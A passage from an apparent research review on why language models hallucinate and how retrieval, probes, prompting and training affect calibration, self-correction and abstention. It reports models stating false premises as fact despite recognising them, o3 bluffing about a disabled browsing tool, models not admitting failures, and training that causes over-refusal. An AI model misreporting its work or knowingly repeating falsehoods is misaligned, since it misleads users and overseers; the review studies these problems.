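| Ten irrelevant | 0.192 | 0.261 |
| One relevant, nine irrelevant | 0.026 | 0.078 |

Confidence here is the share of 16 sampled answers that agree. Both models were far better calibrated with one useful passage among nine irrelevant ones than with no documents. Adding ten more irrelevant passages made little difference. These small models could apparently pick out the useful passage when there was one, which is more than the critics' account suggests. They were much worse at ignoring useless passages and relying on what they had learned in training.

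This is compatible with the finding by Joren and colleagues that models answer too readily when documents are insufficient. The same model may abstain on a question it knows because the passages are useless, and answer one it doesn't know because the passages look promising. In both cases it decides whether to answer based on the documents, without properly comparing them with its own knowledge. Over-refusal increased when the researchers trained models to say "I don't know" to questions they had failed, and fell when they trained them with a mixture of helpful and irrelevant passages.

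### How memory can outweigh a document

A model may ignore a correct document because of how two parts of the network combine to score possible next tokens. Attention heads carry information from earlier text, including retrieved passages, to the position where the model is writing, and feed-forward layers add associations stored in the weights. The 2024 paper *ReDeEP* traces hallucinations in retrieval systems to an imbalance in which the heads that copy from the context contribute too little and certain feed-forward layers contribute too much.

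Suppose that stored associations give "2002" a score of 3 as the year of Kalai's dissertation and "2001" a score of 1. The catalogue entry is in the context, and the attention heads add 2.5 to "2001", bringing it to 3.5. If these are the only two candidates, softmax gives "2001" a probability of 62%. If the heads add only 1, "2001" has a score of 2 and its probability falls to 27%. The document is the same in both cases, and the model will usually write the wrong year in the second. (Real networks have many layers that affect one another, so the contributions don't separate this neatly.)

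*ReDeEP* uses measures of the two contributions to detect likely errors. It also reduces errors by strengthening the copying heads and weakening the feed-forward layers, which changes how the model uses documents in a way that better search can't. But a model that always gave documents more weight would also be more easily misled by false ones. It needs a way to tell whether the document or its own stored knowledge deserves more trust on a given question.

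### How much better retrieval could remove

Defenders of retrieval can point to large gains. On HalluHard's research questions, search raised the share of Opus's claims that their sources supported from 16% to 70%. The models could not open PDFs, which is an ordinary engineering problem. Both models are about a year old, and newer ones may well do better. Without search, GPT-5-thinking, released in August 2025, failed on 64.8% of HalluHard's claims and responses, and GPT-5.2 Thinking, released that December, failed on 53.8%.

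The last of these points supports the critics as much as the defenders. If a newer model makes fewer unsupported claims with the same tools, the improvement came from changing the model, which is what the critics want developers to do. To make the case for retrieval, defenders have to show what better documents would achieve with the same model.

The 115 cases that Joren and colleagues labelled by hand allow a rough estimate of how much perfect retrieval would reduce errors. The estimate assumes that every question would come with sufficient documents, and that each model would do as well on all the questions as it did on those that already had them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's share of wrong answers would then fall from 18% to 3%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 26% to 14%. GPT-4o's would fall only from 14% to 13%, because it already abstained on most questions with insufficient documents, and half its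 errors were on questions with sufficient ones.

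## Whether models can notice their own errors and act on them

GPT-4o would have made nearly as many errors even with perfect retrieval. To deal with such errors itself, a model has to tell them apart from its correct answers and then act, for example by correcting the answer, hedging or abstaining. It can fail at either step. It may have no signal that the year it gave for Kalai's dissertation is wrong, or it may have one and state the year anyway. Psychologists call the two abilities monitoring and control. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), finds mixed evidence on whether language models have them.

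### What it costs to withhold wrong answers

Yona and colleagues argue that the main obstacle is that models discriminate poorly between their correct and incorrect answers. Most of the published AUROC values they reviewed for models' confidence on factual questions fell between 0.70 and 0.85. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task. GPT-4's best result on medical questions was also 0.79, and GPT-4o-mini reached only 0.68 to 0.72 on biographies.

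They simulated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong, to show what such values mean in practice. Right answers tended to get higher confidence scores than wrong ones, but the scores overlapped enough to give an AUROC of 0.71. They then adjusted the scores to be almost perfectly calibrated, so that any remaining loss would come from poor discrimination between right and wrong answers. The table shows what is lost by reducing the wrong answers from 25 to 5 per 100 questions.

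| AUROC | Share of right answers withheld | Right answers shown, out of 75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 52% | 36 |
| 0.85 | about 28% | 54 |
| 0.95 or more | under 5% | over 71 |

Filtering out wrong answers by confidence also removes right ones, because the two groups' confidence scores overlap. With an AUROC of 0.71, a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen right one 29% of the time. To remove 20 of the 25 wrong answers, the system needs a threshold that only the five most confident errors exceed, which also removes about half of the right answers.

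The 5% target is also more lenient than it sounds, because it is a share of all questions, including those the system declined to answer. With an AUROC of 0.71, a reader would see 36 right answers and 5 wrong ones for every 100 questions, so 12% of the answers shown would be wrong. Lowering that to 5% would require withholding about 97% of the right answers, if the scores follow the distributions used in the simulation. Real scores can be much better at separating right answers from wrong ones at the top of the range. In the medical exam study, the best threshold on GPT-4o's token probability removed 87% of the wrong answers and only 21% of the right ones.

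Yona and colleagues know of no method that reaches 0.95 on questions that depend heavily on factual knowledge. They also cite an experiment in which researchers trained models to confess their failings. The models learned to admit deliberate violations of safety rules, but the training did little for hallucinations. One would expect this result if models have no reliable internal sign of many factual errors.

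The best current models may do better than the published values suggest. On the expert questions in AA-Omniscience, Gemini 4 Carbon got 59 of every 100 right and only 5 wrong. Nobody has reported how many of the declined questions it would have got right. If it could have matched the 68 right answers of Claude Fable 5.1, which attempted far more questions, its caution would have lost it 9 right answers, or 13%, while cutting its errors from 32 to 5. That would be a better trade-off than the simulation gives for an AUROC of 0.85. If Carbon knows more than Fable 5.1, it lost more than 9 right answers.

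### Whether better probes would find the signal

Some very high scores support researchers who expect better probes to separate true answers from false ones. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) tested probes on three models and four benchmarks. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.904 to 0.925 on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and at least 0.997 on HaluEval-QA. Methods that compare repeated answers never exceeded 0.55.

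If probes could do this on every kind of question, withholding errors would have little downside. However, HaluEval-QA looks too easy, because a simple measure of how the network's first block spreads its attention scored 0.87 to 0.94. A model has done very little processing at that point, so the wrong answers probably differ from the right ones in some superficial way, such as length or wording. It is also odd that comparing repeated answers did no better than chance here, when semantic entropy, which works the same way, averaged 0.79 elsewhere. Neither benchmark is much evidence of how probes perform on obscure facts, and Yona and colleagues point out that truthfulness probes often generalise poorly.

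Probes can also be useful before a model answers. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes work that uses them to predict from the question alone whether the answer will be correct. A system could then search or abstain without first writing a draft.

A successful probe shows that researchers can find a sign of an error, not that the model uses that sign. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), a study of neurons in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, draws this distinction in its title. A developer can set a threshold for acting on the probe's output, but that is another downstream remedy.

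### Asking for a second look

The simplest test of whether a model can act on its own errors is to let it revise its answers. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes performed worse after trying.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, show how this can happen. Let *A* be a model's accuracy before the second look, *K* the share of right answers it keeps, and *F* the share of wrong answers it fixes. Then

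accuracy afterwards = *A* × *K* + (1 − *A*) × *F*

The table applies this to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The researchers prompted the second look simply by asking the question again.

| Model | Right before, per 100 | Right answers lost | Wrong answers fixed | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 71.0 | 5.9 | 13.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.3 | 3.6 | 6.3 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 92.1 |
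| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 95.9 |

When GPT-4 Turbo reviewed its own answers, it lost twice as many right answers as it gained. It fixed about a quarter of its errors and changed only 3% of its right answers to wrong ones, but it had started with over 14 times as many right answers as wrong ones. As with fact-checking, a better first draft needs a more accurate review to avoid introducing more errors than it fixes.

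Telling a model to be more critical doesn't solve this. Across three tests, a critical prompt raised the share of wrong answers that Llama 3 8B fixed from 29% to 49%, but lowered the share of right answers it kept from 91% to 68%. The prompt seems mainly to have made the model more willing to change its answers, whether right or wrong.

### Errors in a model's own text

A model that fails to correct an error may lack the knowledge to do so, or it may have the knowledge and not apply it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these explanations by planting the same error in either the user's message or the model's own reply. In Tsui's example, when a user asks for the answer to 1 + 1 and adds that it is 3, the model corrects the user. When the user only asks the question and "The answer is 3" is inserted at the start of the model's reply for it to continue, the model stops without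 correcting the error.

Tsui measures the difference as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its accuracy when an error is its own instead of the user's. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the user makes the error, but 20% of the time when the model does, has a blind spot of 75%. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models that don't use extended reasoning, on problems ranging from trivial sums to multi-step mathematics. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%. Missing knowledge can't explain these gaps, because the same model fixed the same error when it was in the user's message.

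Tsui also found a direction in the activations of two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, that distinguishes an error in the user's message from one in the model's reply. Shifting the activations towards the "user" side made the models correct more of their own errors, whereas random shifts of the same size generally had little effect. Adding the word "Wait" after the error also removed most of the blind spot, apparently through a different mechanism. The models were therefore able to correct these errors but didn't normally do so in their own text.

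However, these errors were planted, and many were easy to spot. Tsui also collected real errors that models had made in mathematics and factual writing, and showed them to the models as if they came from a user. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, and may have lacked the knowledge to recognise the rest. The blind spot is real, but it may account for only a small share of the errors that models make in practice. Asking a second copy of a model to review the draft may therefore not catch many more.

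### Doubt in the middle of reasoning

Most of these tests examine how a model handles an error already in the text. Theron's *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* tests whether models notice an error as they make it. Four open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters solved maths problems step by step. After each step, they stated their confidence in that step and in the whole solution so far. Claude Opus 5.5 then located the first wrong step in each of the 2,017 faulty solutions. In a blind check of 30 solutions, Theron agreed with its choice in 28.

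At their first error, the models' reported confidence averaged 95% to 99.9%, depending on the model. Llama's confidence in the solution so far fell by 10 points or more at 8.7% of first errors, compared with 4.1% of similar steps in sound solutions. In the other three models, such drops occurred at fewer than 2% of first errors. Because a solution is more likely to contain an error as it gets longer, Theron compared confidence only between steps at the same position. The AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.56, at best slightly better than chance.

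Theron then cut the solutions off at the step containing the error, replaced the stated confidence with either 95% or 10%, and let the models continue. Theron also made similar cuts in correct solutions to measure how much harm unjustified doubt does. The table gives the percentage of continuations that ended in the right answer.

| Model | Wrong step, marked 95% | Wrong step, marked 10% | Sound step, marked 95% | Sound step, marked 10% |
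|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.2 | 27.5 | 92.6 | 89.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6 | 20.8 | 81.8 | 68.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7 | 8.4 | 69.7 | 62.1 |
| Phi-4 | 2.0 | 24.5 | 93.8 | 75.7 |

The low number helped all four models recover from errors, even though it gave them no information about what was wrong. But it also made them abandon sound reasoning. Llama gained 10.2 points at wrong steps and lost 13.0 at sound ones. An external monitor that inserts doubt would therefore help Llama only if more than

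13.0 / (10.2 + 13.0) = 56%

of the steps it flagged were really wrong. For Qwen the figure is 36%, and for Mistral 67%. Theron also tried telling the models to re-examine their work whenever confidence fell below 50%. Phi-4 then recovered from 38.5% of the errors marked 10%, but Llama's loss at sound steps grew to 22.8 points.

The models changed course when they encountered doubt, whether or not it was justified, which is a form of control without monitoring. They may still have had some internal sign of their errors, because Theron measured only the percentages they wrote. In the medical exam study, token probabilities distinguished correct from incorrect answers much better than stated confidence did, and the same could be true of reasoning steps.

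### Recognising a false claim and going along with it

Models sometimes let an error pass even though they can recognise it. For *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) used Claude to help write 300 requests, each containing a false premise. One was for the key features of Tesla's Model S when it launched in 2008, although the car came out in 2012. They gave each request to eight models, first by itself and then within up to ten ordinary tasks. In a task, the user might say they are writing a thesis, ask for a particular format, and add that no disclaimers are needed.

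DeepSeek-V3.2 pointed out the wrong date when it received the Tesla request by itself. But when the user was writing a literature review and wanted formal prose covering only what the request outlined, the model described the 2008 launch as fact.

The suppression rate in the table is the share of premises that a model corrected in isolation but accepted in at least one task.

| Model | Corrected in isolation | Suppression rate |
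|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 89.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.7% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.3% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97.0% | 46.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.7% | 19.3% |

These rates overstate how often a user would meet the problem, because a single failure in ten attempts is enough to count. A model with a 15% chance of accepting a premise on each independent attempt would have a suppression rate of about 80%. The problem is still serious for some models. In a separate test that reports a single condition combining all parts of the task, DeepSeek accepted 60% of the premises without hedging, GPT-5.1 accepted 30%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 4%.

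Instructions that discouraged comments had the most effect. With only a word limit, GPT-5.1 accepted 10% of the premises. When the user also asked it to state the claim as fact without caveats, it accepted 90%. The model was partly doing what the user asked, but someone who wants no caveats in a thesis presumably still wants the dates to be correct. Adding an instruction to ignore safety guidelines reduced the acceptance rate to 38%, perhaps because it triggered the model's training to refuse suspicious requests.

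### Whether the model registered the error

Chen and colleagues argue that the models still register the error in these cases and that the task affects only what they do about it. They examined 134 premises that Qwen3.5-9B had corrected in isolation but accepted in a task. At the words of the false claim, the model's activations were almost identical in the two conditions, and it assigned those words about the same probability. At the end of the prompt, where the reply begins, the activations in the middle layers differed clearly between conditions. Attention to the false claim was about 40% lower in early layers in the task condition. It was at least twice as high in later layers, but the researchers argue that the model had already settled on complying by then.

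The match at the false claim is weaker evidence than it looks. These models process text from left to right, so later words in a prompt can't change the activations at earlier ones. In the paper's examples, the format and the instructions against comments come after the false claim, so they couldn't have affected how the model represented it. The activations for a true claim would probably match just as well. The model's correction of the same claims in isolation is better evidence that it had the relevant knowledge.

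Steering provides further evidence. Chen and colleagues took the average difference between the activations at the end of the isolated prompts and those at the end of the task prompts. They then added this "correction direction" at a middle layer while the model wrote:

*h*′ = *h* + α*d*

where *h* is the model's activations, *d* is the direction scaled to a length of 1, and α sets the strength. Their other method needs no example pairs. It finds the words that get much more attention in late layers than in early ones, which are usually those of the false claim, and adds their average activations back in at the final layer.

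| Method | Qwen: premises corrected | Qwen: general knowledge and reasoning test | Llama: premises corrected | Llama: general knowledge and reasoning test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 77.6% | 39.6% | 21.4% |
| Instruction to check facts | 20.5% | 78.9% | 38.1% | 20.6% |
| Correction direction | 58.2% | 61.0% | 53.7% | 34.0% |
| Amplifying the claim | 32.8% | 86.7% | 50.0% | 28.8% |

Qwen starts at zero because the researchers selected premises it had failed to correct. Steering it along the correction direction made it correct more than half of them, compared with about 10% for a random direction, so Qwen evidently had information that it wasn't using. But the same steering lowered Qwen's score on the general test by almost 17 points. Amplifying the claim avoided that drop but recovered fewer corrections. The paper also doesn't measure how often a steered model would object to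 a true premise, which matters to anyone who wants to use the method, given how much damage unjustified doubt did in Theron's experiment.

### How a model decides whether it knows a name

Research on how models decline questions shows in more detail how an internal signal controls behaviour. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked two small Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

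They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In the middle layers, they found some features that are active almost exclusively on known names and others almost exclusively on unknown ones. One of the "unknown" features is active on the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and on a made-up Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine".

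Ferrando and colleagues tested whether these features affect behaviour by changing them artificially. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smaller model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unfamiliar names, as well as a question about a famous player. Strengthening the "known" feature made it invent details about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The "unknown" feature also weakened the attention heads that normally carry facts about a name to the position in the text where the answer begins. The effects were similar but smaller in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

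The researchers found these features using the base model, before its chat training, yet the features also controlled when the chat model declined to answer. Training the model to say "I don't know" seems to have used a familiarity signal that already existed.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that works in a similar way. In this circuit, which is behind the Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin examples, familiarity suppresses a default refusal.

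A model can recognise a name without knowing the fact being asked about. A signal of this kind could therefore also explain why models in HalluHard's side experiment abstained more on invented items and gave more wrong answers about obscure real ones.

Things other than knowledge also affect the signal. Anthropic researchers report on their Transformer Circuits Thread that asking a Claude Haiku model to play a child made its "I don't know" features more active, even on a question it could normally answer.

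### What the evidence covers

Researchers need access to a model's activations to study signals like these, so the experiments on internal mechanisms described here used open models with at most 9 billion parameters, except for Anthropic's work on its own Haiku models. Behavioural tests cover larger models, but the newest in the correction-suppression study, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are about a year old. None of the experiments tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, so it isn't known whether current models have the same blind spots or how their familiarity signals work.

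There is some reason to expect models to improve. Models trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot in Tsui's tests. On two of the three problem sets, one 70-billion-parameter model did slightly better when the error was in its own text than when it was in someone else's. Yona and colleagues also cite evidence that reasoning models express their confidence more accurately.

In some studies, longer reasoning increased hallucination and made models less likely to abstain. Whether longer reasoning helps may depend on the task. A model that has made a slip in a calculation can redo the written steps, but one that has misremembered the title of a dissertation has no steps to redo. Unless it recalls something that conflicts with the title, more reasoning may only give it more time to justify the mistake.

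## Whether better self-regulation can be prompted or trained

Evidence that models regulate themselves badly is useful to developers only if they can fix the problem. A lower error rate doesn't prove that a method has improved self-regulation, because a model can also reduce its errors by hedging on everything or by learning cues that fit only one set of questions. A confidence threshold outside the model might also achieve the same reduction without any retraining.

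### Telling a model what an answer is worth

The prompt is the easiest thing to change. Changing it is still a downstream remedy, but it can show whether a model is able to act on its uncertainty when it has a reason to. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) added to factual questions a request for the model's confidence, an announced scoring scheme and five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. The scheme offered 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". An answer with probability *p* of being right is therefore worth 2*p* − 1 points on average, so a model that maximised its score would answer only when it was more than 70% sure.

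The researchers made the model guess after every "I don't know" so they could count how many of the withheld answers would have been right. They scored each method by taking the share of wrong answers it withheld and subtracting the share of right answers it withheld. A model that abstains at random scores about 0, and one that withholds all of its wrong answers and none of its right ones scores 1.

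On PopQA, a test of mostly obscure facts, GPT-5 mini normally answered 97% of questions, and 53% of its answers were wrong. With the I-CALM prompt, it answered 56% of questions, and 36% of its answers were wrong. It withheld 64% of its wrong answers and 19% of its right ones. The next table compares the prompt with an outside threshold on stated confidence, set to let through the same number of answers.

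| Model | Questions answered | Score with I-CALM | Score with outside threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56% | 0.444 | 0.482 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 71% | 0.380 | 0.328 |
| Llama 3 8B | 45% | 0.490 | 0.275 |

The paper reports an average improvement of 28.7% over the threshold, but most of it comes from Llama, a small, older model. Llama gained 78%, while Gemini gained 16% and GPT-5 mini lost 8%.

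GPT-5 mini also didn't calculate when to answer from the payoffs, which seem to work mainly as a hint that abstaining is welcome. When Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100, a model maximising its points should have answered only when it was more than 99.4% sure. GPT-5 mini withheld 47% of its wrong answers, compared with 48% before. When they instead raised the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40, no answer could have been worth giving, but the model still gave 68% of its right ones.

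Asking for a confidence figure did more to help models choose when to abstain. Without that request, GPT-5 mini abstained more often but was worse at choosing when to do so. It answered only 25% of questions, and its score fell to 0.30.

### Asking agents to be humble

Agents that search and reason over many steps have more chances both to notice a conflict in the evidence and to lose track of it. In *Accurate but Not Humble*, Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions on which the underlying model confidently held a wrong belief. They then added a clause to the prompt telling the agents to consider whether the evidence could support a different conclusion, name any conflict they found, and report remaining doubt in the final answer, which they still had to give.

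The table shows results on MoNaCo, a set of questions that require combining information from many documents. An answer counts as admitting a conflict only if it names a specific disagreement or alternative, so "This may be wrong" does not count.

| Model running the agent | Wrong answers admitting a conflict, before | After | Accuracy, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.6% | 60.7% | 30.1% | 23.2% |
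| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.9% | 60.8% | 8.3% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 16.7% | 44.9% | 26.9% | 25.9% |

The agents could evidently express doubt that they normally left out. But across five agents and three tests, accuracy was lower with prompting than without it in nine of the 15 combinations and higher in five. Some of these changes are probably noise, since several combinations had fewer than 15 questions and the researchers didn't test the differences for significance.

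A bigger gap in the evidence is that Sun and colleagues counted admissions of conflict only in wrong answers. If GPT-5 also reported conflicts in 60% of its right answers, the clause would have changed only its style, and the reports wouldn't help readers decide which answers to check. Even with the clause, GPT-5 showed almost no sign of recognising conflicts in the steps before its final answer, though this could be because OpenAI hides much of the model's reasoning.

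### A reward for honest confidence

Training can change how a model tends to respond, which is what the critics want. In reinforcement learning, a model answers each training question several times, a program scores the answers, and training makes answers that score above average more likely. If the program rewards only right answers, training does not encourage the model to state its confidence honestly.

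Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used a reward that gives it one. The model answers and then states a confidence *p* between 0 and 1. It earns 2*p* − *p*² if the answer is right and −*p*² if it is wrong. Let *q* be the real chance that the answer is right. The expected reward is

*q*(2*p* − *p*²) − (1 − *q*)*p*² = 2*pq* − *p*² = *q*² − (*p* − *q*)²

The last term is the square of the gap between the stated confidence and the real chance of being right, so the model does best by stating *p* = *q*. Suppose it answers that Kalai finished the doctorate in 2001 and has a 60% chance of being right. Stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, while stating 95% earns about 0.24 and stating 30% earns 0.27. The *q*² term also rewards accuracy, so the model can't maximise its reward just by stating low confidence in bad answers.

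Suppose the model answers one question four times. Two answers are right, with stated confidences of 90% and 50%, and two are wrong, with 20% and 90%. The rewards are 0.99, 0.75, −0.04 and −0.81, and their average is 0.22. The confident error is furthest from the average, so training discourages it most strongly.

Guo and colleagues compared this training with simpler methods on five sets of factual questions.

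| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Wrong answers with confidence above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 24.5% | 36 points | 88.5% |
| Asking the model whether its answer is right | 24.4% | 34 points | 39.7% |
| Rescaling its confidence from outside | 24.5% | 17 points | 53.4% |
| Training it to copy confidence labels | 21.1% | 23 points | 7.3% |
| Reinforcement learning with the reward above | 27.4% | 4 points | 3.2% |

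These results look excellent, but neither of the last two columns measures discrimination. A model that is right 27% of the time could do well on both by stating 27% confidence for every answer.

The Brier score, where lower is better, can rule this out. In a separate evaluation, the trained model was right 35.8% of the time. If it had stated 35.8% confidence for every answer, its Brier score would have been 0.358 × 0.642, or about 0.230. Its actual score was 0.166. The untrained model scored 0.504, much worse than a constant confidence would have scored. The trained model's confidence therefore carried information about which answers were right.

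### Marking doubt during reasoning

A confidence score at the end comes too late to change the answer. Guo and colleagues therefore also trained a model to write a marker for uncertainty whenever its reasoning seemed unreliable. A right answer scored 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer scored −2 without the marker and 0 with it. If *q* is the chance of being right, the expected score is 7*q* − 2 without the marker and 3.5*q* with it, so using the marker gives a higher expected score when *q* is below about 57%.

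After training, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59% across six sets of questions. Accuracy also rose, from 17.7% to 28.5%, but apparently because the model had learned to finish its answers. It wrote its answer on the required final line only 58.9% of the time before training and 99.9% of the time after. Among responses with an answer on that line, accuracy was about 30% before training and 29% after.

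Guo and colleagues compared activations in each layer before and after the two kinds of training. Training the final confidence score left the overall pattern of activations almost unchanged and mainly affected the probabilities of the digits in the score. Training the marker changed the later layers progressively, along with the words around each marker. They conclude that the first method brought out a signal the model already had, while the second built a new internal state. The conclusion about the first method fits the finding by Ferrando and colleagues that chat training made use of a familiarity signal already present in the base model.

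If the signal is already in the model's activations, a probe might detect it without any retraining. A probe on the untrained model's activations flagged 86% of wrong answers and, by calculation from the published rates, about 28% of right ones. The system with the trained marker did slightly better, flagging 88% of wrong answers and about 25% of right ones, but it also uses a probe to decide which markers should trigger a search.

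### Learning when to abstain

*CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to answer from five retrieved Wikipedia passages or say "I don't know". A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. The reward also subtracts half the squared difference between the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the model's confidence, which is the average probability of the answer's tokens.

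The reward for abstaining depends on how the model did on its other attempts at the same question. Suppose five attempts gave an answer, of which one was right and four were wrong. The method starts by treating every possible accuracy on the question as equally likely. After five such results, it calculates an 89% chance that the model's accuracy on this question is below one half. The abstention reward is

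0.5 × (2 × 0.89 − 1) ≈ 0.39

If four of the five answers had been right, abstaining would have lost 0.39 points instead. The model therefore learns to abstain on questions it usually gets wrong and to answer those it usually gets right.

The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions, calculated from the paper's scores. All methods used the same passages. TruthRL is an earlier method with fixed rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer.

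| Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that allows "I don't know" | 27.5% | 36.6% | 36.0% |
| Training that rewards only right answers | 49.5% | 50.5% | 0.1% |
| TruthRL | 33.7% | 19.4% | 46.9% |
| CalibraRL | 26.5% | 12.1% | 61.4% |

Compared with the prompt, CalibraRL made two-thirds fewer errors and gave only one fewer right answer per 100 questions. The documents were the same, so this large gain came from the change in the model alone.

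CalibraRL compares less favourably with training that rewards only right answers. The model trained that way got 49.5% right, and CalibraRL lost 46% of those right answers while removing 76% of the wrong ones. In the simulation by Yona and colleagues, a signal with an AUROC of 0.71 lost 52% of right answers while removing 80% of wrong ones. CalibraRL therefore seems to have made the model much more cautious without making it unusually good at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. It is better than always answering if a wrong answer does more than about 0.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good. If the harm and the good are equal, TruthRL does about as well as CalibraRL.

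Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the training carried over to other datasets. A model trained on TriviaQA gave 9.7 more right answers than wrong ones per 100 questions on Natural Questions, compared with 14.4 for the model trained on Natural Questions. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining documents, it gave slightly more wrong answers than right ones. The paper doesn't test whether a simple outside method, a threshold on the token probabilities of a model trained to answer everything, would have done as well as CalibraRL.

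### Matching words to the model's own confidence

Training a model to express uncertainty faithfully needs a different reward, because faithfulness is judged against the model's own consistency rather than against the truth. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this. Gal Yona, who had previously argued for this goal, is one of the researchers.

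The model writes an answer and gives each sentence a confidence score. The training compares each score with how consistently the model makes the same claim in other attempts. It also rewards correctness, ordinary calibration and the right format. The new step is that the model must predict what share of its confidence scores will match its consistency. If *F* is the real share and *F*′ the prediction, the accuracy of this self-assessment is

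*Z* = 1 − (*F*′ − *F*)²

When an answer's scores are more faithful than average, the training multiplies the extra credit for faithfulness by 1 + *Z*. Suppose two answers each earn 0.2 points above the average for faithfulness, and 80% of the scores in each match. If the model predicted that 90% would match in the first answer, *Z* is 0.99 and the credit becomes 0.40. If it predicted 20% for the second, *Z* is 0.64 and the credit becomes 0.33. The model therefore earns more credit when it predicts more accurately how well it has judged itself.

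The researchers trained small models on 2,000 PopQA questions and tested them on ten tasks, including mathematics and science. The table gives the models' average score for faithful confidence, where 1 is perfect.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Prompting | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Reinforcement learning without the self-assessment step | 0.77 | 0.51 |
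| Reinforcement learning with it | 0.84 | 0.83 |

With specialised prompts, GPT-5 scored 0.61 on the same tests and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70. Liu and colleagues say that self-assessment improves on ordinary reinforcement learning by up to 63%, but that figure is for Qwen, whose ordinary training failed to carry over to most of the other tasks. The improvement for Llama was 9%.

These results are the best evidence here that models learn more than a style of hedging. A model that hedged whenever it saw a rare name would do well on PopQA and badly on mathematics. The gains transferred in both directions, with training on maths word problems giving average scores of 0.80 and 0.81. The models' accuracy did not fall.

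The training has less effect on whether the model's confidence matches the correctness of its answers. For Llama, the Brier score between consistency and correctness, where lower is better, was 0.26 with the self-assessment step and 0.20 with ordinary reinforcement learning. The trained model also produces only numbers, so faithful wording still depends on a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which turns them into phrases such as "probably".

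### Teaching models to admit failure

Sometimes a model has clear evidence that it has failed and only has to admit it. OpenAI's work on confessions in 2025 rewarded models for reporting their own failings. Yona and colleagues point out that this had only a weak effect on hallucinations. That makes sense, because a model that breaks a rule has a record in its context of what it did, while one that invents a title may have no evidence that the title is false.

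A model's habit of admitting failure can be fragile, even when failure is easy to check. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) studied a puzzle in which a model must combine four numbers to reach a target. They started with a small Qwen model that already admitted about two-thirds of its failures and trained it 20 times with reinforcement learning that rewarded only solving the puzzle.

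The 20 models were fairly similar in ability, solving between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. In one test, the researchers copied a half-trained model ten times and changed only the randomness in the rest of its training. The copies admitted between 11% and 88% of their failures.

The same thing happened with a harmless phrase. When the starting model sometimes began with "Thanks for the question" for no particular reason, its use after training ranged from 0% to 90%. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to use the phrase, 19 of the 20 models still followed the rule perfectly after training. How often models admit failure therefore seems to vary because the reward neither encourages nor discourages it, not because models are especially reluctant to admit mistakes.

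This is a problem for anyone who hopes that general training will produce honest models as a by-product, but less so for methods that reward honesty directly. OpenAI used such rewards to train GPT-5-thinking, which bluffed about a disabled browsing tool far less often than o3. Feng and colleagues found that direct rewards can restore disclosure if the model still sometimes discloses failures, but can't reinforce a behaviour that has disappeared from its answers.

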